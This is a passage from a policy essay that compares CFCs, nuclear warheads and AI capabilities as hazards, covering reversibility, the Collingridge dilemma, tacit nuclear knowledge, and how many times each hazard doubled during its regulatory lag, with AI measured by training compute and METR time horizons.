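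Legislators can also make a rule less costly to reverse. A review date, a trial period or a gradual start lets them change it before companies have spent most of the money needed to comply. Pindyck, whose examples mainly involve a single permanent cut in emissions, acknowledges that treating all the costs of such a cut as unrecoverable may be extreme.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting is useful only if a government can still act once it knows more. The Collingridge dilemma is that by then people may depend on the technology, which makes control expensive. Pindyck assumes in his example that the policy costs the same after ten years as it does today. If growing dependence raised that cost by more than about 13%, from $2 billion to over $2.26 billion, acting now would be better.

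CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma well. Companies had been selling them for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland's warning, and refrigeration depended on them. But control turned out to be affordable because chemists found substitutes.

Nuclear weapons fit less well, because the main obstacle to early control was rivalry rather than ignorance. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb could do, and only one country could make it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected the plan.

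Open-weight AI is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma. The developer loses control of the model on the day it publishes the weights, just as millions of people start to discover what the model can do. Giving selected outside users access before publication, as with Claude Mythos Preview, lets a developer learn from them while it can still change its mind. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and policies that people can correct later, because forecasts of their effects will often be wrong.

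### Removing CFCs and bomb uranium

Governments can undo part of a hazard by paying to remove it, but this works for CFCs only before they escape. Technicians can destroy recovered refrigerant at high temperature, and in November 2026 members of the Montreal Protocol approved another method, the steam plasma arc, for such concentrated sources.

Insulating foam is harder to deal with because the gas is spread through many small bubbles. Megan Lickley, who led the 2020 study of CFC banks, suggests carefully removing the foam when a building is demolished and burying it, so that the gas doesn't escape as the foam breaks apart. She considers this cheap compared with many other ways to cut greenhouse gases.

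The amount that can be recovered shrinks every year. According to Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use*, Lickley's team estimated that leaks from the banks between 2000 and 2020 had the same warming effect as 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that leaks from 2020 to 2100 would add the equivalent of another 9 billion. About three-quarters of the century's total had therefore escaped by 2020, and no collection programme could recover it.

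Bomb material doesn't leak away like this, so removal can start late and still achieve a great deal. Under the 1993 Megatons to Megawatts agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor fuel. Russia delivered the fuel to the United States from 1995 to 2013, and it supplied about a tenth of American electricity during that time.

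Dismantling a warhead is reversible as long as its owner keeps the uranium, because engineers can make it into another weapon. Once the uranium has been diluted and used as fuel in a power station, it cannot go back into a bomb. But the programme that diluted Russian uranium removed only part of the stock, and Russia still has several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

This programme was so large partly because power companies wanted the fuel and Russia badly needed the income in the 1990s. Destroying CFCs yields no comparable product to sell, so governments or buyers of carbon credits have to pay for collection.

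### Reducing vulnerability to AI misuse

Nobody can recall published weights, so the practical alternative is to fix the flaws that attackers could use a model to find. Defenders can do this without knowing who has the model or where it is running.

Unrepaired software flaws are a stock. Repairs reduce it, while programmers and AI systems add to it by writing new code. A large repair campaign therefore helps for only a limited time unless new software also becomes safer. Each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders have to repeat the search. Organisations can limit the damage from flaws they haven't found by keeping backups that intruders can't reach and separating important systems from the rest of the network.

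This approach doesn't suit every kind of misuse. No software update can protect somebody from a fake nude image made from an ordinary photograph. Governments can punish the people who make such images and require websites to remove them, but neither measure repairs the harm to the victim once the images have spread.

### Can people forget how to build the bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that building a nuclear weapon requires tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice or from one another and cannot fully write down. If all design work stopped and the experienced designers died without training successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi were responding to a common argument against nuclear disarmament, that nobody can uninvent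 the bomb.

Their evidence starts with the original bomb project at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the laboratory was for about forty people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physicists had understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943, but they had underestimated practical tasks such as moulding high explosives without cracks or bubbles, shaping plutonium, and making all the detonators fire at almost the same instant.

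Written instructions didn't remove these difficulties. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

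Computers had not replaced experienced designers either. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even their best programs left out important physics. The designers considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the result. In the mid-1990s, the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country had been devastated by war and spent much of the four years producing plutonium. The designers also had an interest in stressing that their judgement was irreplaceable, since this was an argument for keeping their laboratories open.

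The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, which Nautilus describes in *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, directly challenges this argument. An American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design. But they never had to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi think most of the tacit knowledge lies in the building.

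MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take shortcuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument applies better to the compact, reliable warheads of a modern arsenal. A crude bomb could still destroy a city, so control over uranium and plutonium would remain essential even if most of the skill disappeared.

Governments can also deliberately preserve the skill. American laboratories have not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, but they have used supercomputers and smaller experiments to train new weapons scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Some supporters of disarmament want states to retain the ability to rebuild their weapons, so that each would be afraid to cheat. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* calls this "virtual deterrence". It would require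 states to preserve the skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi hope will fade.

Forgetting would therefore have to be a broad policy. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that a state makes disarmament hard to reverse by dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions, and by changing what the weapons mean to people.

The same hope is weaker for AI. Training a leading model takes practical skill that a company could lose if its engineers left. But once the model is trained, its abilities are stored in a file that a computer can copy exactly without their help.

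## The three hazards on a common scale

Because a year's delay matters far more when a hazard grows fast, calendar years are a poor way to compare slow hazards with fast ones. A fairer unit is the number of times the hazard doubles during the response lag. If it grows from H₀ to H₁ in that time, the number of doublings is

n = log₂(H₁/H₀)

With steady growth, n is the lag divided by the doubling time. If a warning comes when a hazard is at a sixteenth of its dangerous level, people have four doublings in which to respond, however fast it grows, so a response that takes five doublings comes too late.

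### CFCs: no doubling in production, one in the air

The highest growth rate in the simulations of a world without the treaty was 7% a year. At that rate, CFC emissions would have doubled about 1.3 times in the 13 years between the 1974 warning and the 1987 treaty (13 × log₂ 1.07 ≈ 1.3).

Actual production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 did not grow between 1974 and 1987. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry compilation, puts their combined output at 812,522 tonnes in 1974, 599,482 in 1982 and 806,776 in 1987. Output fell by a quarter and then recovered to 1% below its 1974 level, so the number of doublings was zero. Output of other CFCs did grow, and that of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, more than doubled between 1980 and 1987. Total CFC production rose from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 1,170,000 in 1987, which is about a third of a doubling.

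But the hazard is the total amount of gas in the air, not the amount produced each year. The same records show that companies had made 7.5 million tonnes of the two main gases by the end of 1974 and 16.4 million by the end of 1987. Some of this had broken down, and some was still in equipment and foam. The slump in spray-can sales stopped annual production from growing for thirteen years, but the one-box model implies that the amount in the air still about doubled over that time, assuming every tonne escaped in the year it was made.

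### Warheads: one doubling or more than three

According to CNDP's table, the world's stockpile grew from 33,977 warheads in 1963 to 70,481 in 1986, a factor of 2.07, or 1.05 doublings in 23 years. In the same period, the Soviet stockpile grew from 4,238 to 45,000, a factor of 10.6, or 3.4 doublings.

The suspicious jump in the Soviet estimate for 1986 makes little difference. If we take the 1985 figures as the peak, the world total doubled 0.9 times and the Soviet stockpile 3.2 times. The choice of stockpile matters much more. An American planner worried about Soviet missiles faced a hazard that doubled every seven years, while the world total took about 22 years to double.

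### AI by training computation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the first of the postponed duties for high-risk AI systems will apply on 2 December 2027, 6.6 years later. How many times AI capabilities will have doubled by then depends on the measure used.

The easiest quantity to count is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a leading language model. It has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it doubles about 15 times during the lag (6.6 × log₂ 5). Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth gives between 13 and 17 doublings. The final year of the lag is still a projection, but at the central rate 13 doublings have already happened.

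The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its capabilities. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI's Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computation to train as GPT-5, which was released a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gain associated with each doubling of training computation has also changed. It was about 2.6 points when the best ECI score was rising by 6 points a year, and has been about 6 points since reasoning models appeared.

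### AI by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring what AI can do. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and α sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that h describes the difficulty of the task, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

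*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks.

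Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that the earlier plot showed a doubling time of four months.

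If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that, it will double about 16 times between the Act's proposal and December 2027. It would double 11 times if the doubling time were seven months throughout, and 20 times if it were four.

The count is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an analyst writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but wouldn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that hasn't been tested.

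The level also varies widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and estimated one model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. In other fields the horizon has followed a similar exponential trend from a different starting level, so the number of doublings may be similar even if the horizons differ in length.

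Ramez Naam disputes even the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings. Even if the whole gap had opened since 2021, which is unlikely, 11 of the 16 doublings would remain. The objection is stronger for the coming years, because the gap may keep widening.

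### Why the ECI has no doubling time

The best ECI score has no meaningful doubling time because the scale has no natural zero. Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 the score rose from 126 to 162.5, which would count as about a third of a doubling. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the index would work exactly as before, but the same progress would count as about one and a quarter doublings. An early version of the index used a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.7 instead of its present 150.

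Time does have a true zero, so a time horizon can double, but it is less clear whether capability doubles with it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. The horizon has doubled with each additional 6 percentage points. On this view, the ECI and the time horizon show much the same progress, and one looks steady and the other explosive only because their vertical axes differ.

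Lewis suggests that the curve is exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, so a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will keep doubling its horizon. It would also be odd to treat hours as capability, because the single upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would then count as a bigger advance than everything before it.

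Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About four of AI's recent doublings fall in this easier range.

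### Which measure comes closest to a hazard

The time horizon comes closest of the three, particularly when analysts calculate it from hacking tasks alone. An intruder has to complete a long series of steps, and the horizon measures how long a series a model can manage. It is also useful to someone who rejects the idea that capability doubles, because they can estimate when models will reach a given task length without judging how much "more capable" those models will be. If a dangerous attack would take an expert 20 hours and models can now do one-hour tasks, the horizon has to double 4.3 times, which would take about 17 months at the recent rate.

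It is still unclear how well this measures danger. A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try a thousand targets but useless to one who gets a single attempt. METR's tasks have mostly been well-defined software problems that a computer can grade, and harm may depend on judgment that such tasks don't test. In the new update, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work within a year, so the weakness may not last.

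The horizon also doesn't measure how many people have access to a model or how well potential victims have protected themselves. Training computation doesn't measure these or the ability itself, but it is more useful for forecasting and for writing rules, because officials can set a threshold before anybody trains the model.

### The comparison in one table

| | CFCs | Nuclear warheads | AI capabilities |
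|---|---|---|---|
| Growth during the lag | Production of the two main gases flat; amount in the air about 5% a year | World total 3% a year; Soviet total 11% | Training computation fivefold a year; time horizon doubles every 4 to 7 months |
| Lag | 13 years, from warning to treaty | 23 years, from test ban to peak | 6.6 years, from proposal to high-risk duties |
| Doublings during the lag | 0 in production; about 1 in the air | 1 worldwide; 3.4 in the Soviet Union | About 15 by training computation; about 16 by time horizon; undefined for the ECI |
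| Growth after action | EESC over the middle latitudes rose by about a quarter | None once governments chose to hold fewer | Unknown, because no lasting rule has yet limited capability |
| Persistence | Lifetimes of 52 and 102 years | Until the owner dismantles them | Indefinite for downloaded models; up to the provider for hosted ones |
| Reversibility | People can collect gas from equipment, but not from the air | Dismantling works, and diluted uranium cannot return to a bomb as it is | Hosted models can go offline in hours; nobody can recall published weights |

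The three lags begin and end at different kinds of events. The CFC lag runs from a scientific warning to the year emissions peaked, as the definition of a response lag requires. The nuclear lag starts with a treaty that was never meant to limit warheads. The AI lag starts with a draft law and ends with duties on particular uses, which won't stop models from improving. The AI figure therefore measures how far the technology advanced while one law was taking effect, not how much more dangerous AI became.

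### Changing the growth rates and the dates

CFC production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974. If that growth had continued until 1987, production would have doubled two to three times. The number of AI doublings stays well above this range under most changes to a single assumption. If training computation had grown only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are now growing, it would still have doubled almost nine times in 6.6 years. It would have doubled only once if it had grown by 11% a year.

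AI also stays ahead when the lag is measured over a shorter period. The shortest defensible lag runs from the open letter of March 2023 to August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. In those 28 months, training computation and the time horizon each doubled between five and six times.

Making both changes gives about three doublings, slightly fewer than for the Soviet stockpile. So the conclusion that AI grew more during its lag than the other hazards did during theirs holds despite a large error in either the growth rate or the dates, but not in both.

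The comparison also depends on the year the nuclear count starts. In 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the world had 11 warheads. By 1986 the total had doubled 12.6 times, close to the figures for AI. The claim that no earlier hazard doubled so many times before governments controlled it therefore needs a justification for starting the count in 1963.

A more robust result is that even legislation that is quick by parliamentary standards is slow for a hazard growing as fast as AI training computation. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's recent fast amendment to the AI Act, took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, training computation doubles about one and a half times, slightly more than CFC emissions would have in thirteen years at 7% growth.

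### Growth may slow, or speed up

Training computation cannot grow fivefold a year forever. Part of the growth has come from training runs becoming about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest runs will last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036) and that much longer ones are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

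Construction is another limit. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and one that Meta is building should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2.2-fold growth a year. Developers can train a model across several sites, but they would have to do much more of this to keep up the old pace.

Other evidence points towards acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence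 METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

Neither possibility changes the count for the AI Act much, since only a year of the lag remains. The total would be about 15 doublings if the horizon's doubling time went back to seven months, and about 19 if it fell to two months. For a new law that took equally long, there would be 11 doublings at the slower rate and 40 at the faster one. No measure of AI has followed a single trend for long enough to justify a forecast that far ahead.

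### Objections to comparing the cases

A doubling doesn't mean the same thing in different units. Twice as much chlorine destroys roughly twice as much ozone over a wide range, but twice as many warheads don't make war twice as likely. Counting doublings also gives a lot of weight to growth from a tiny base. The Soviet Union went from one warhead in 1949 to 4,238 in 1963, which is 12 doublings. The next 3.4 doublings added almost ten times as many warheads as the first 12. Some of AI's doublings since 2021 may have had little consequence, like those early Soviet ones. The number of doublings shows how quickly a forecast goes out of date, but we can't use it to rank the three hazards by danger.

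The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. CFCs and warheads are both hazards that governments eventually reduced. The comparison omits carbon dioxide, whose emissions have risen since governments agreed in 1992 to limit its build-up. Leaving out such failures makes the usual lag look shorter than it is, which makes the case for acting early look weaker. Leaving out false alarms makes that case look stronger. In the early 1970s, for example, scientists feared that hundreds of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, but airlines never bought such a fleet. Three chosen cases can show how a mechanism works, but not how often a warning justifies a quick response.

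AI also brings benefits that grow with the hazard. Manufacturers could replace CFCs and still make working refrigerators, because cooling did not require chlorine. But the same ability to find software flaws helps people both fix and exploit them, and no substitute offers only the benefit. Providers can try to separate good uses from bad ones with safeguards, but this is harder than changing a refrigerant. A long lag in AI regulation therefore has a benefit that a long lag in CFC regulation mostly lacked, and counting doublings does not include it.

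Software can also change much faster than refrigerators or missiles. During the ten years that a refrigerator holds its CFC-12, a hazard growing by 5% a year goes through 0.7 doublings. During the week or less that a provider takes to add a safeguard to a hosted model, training computation goes through about a twentieth of a doubling. Relative to the growth of the hazard, this part of the response is faster for AI than it was for CFCs, except with downloaded models, whose users can ignore any update. Most of the 6.6-year lag came from drafting, negotiation and unfinished standards.
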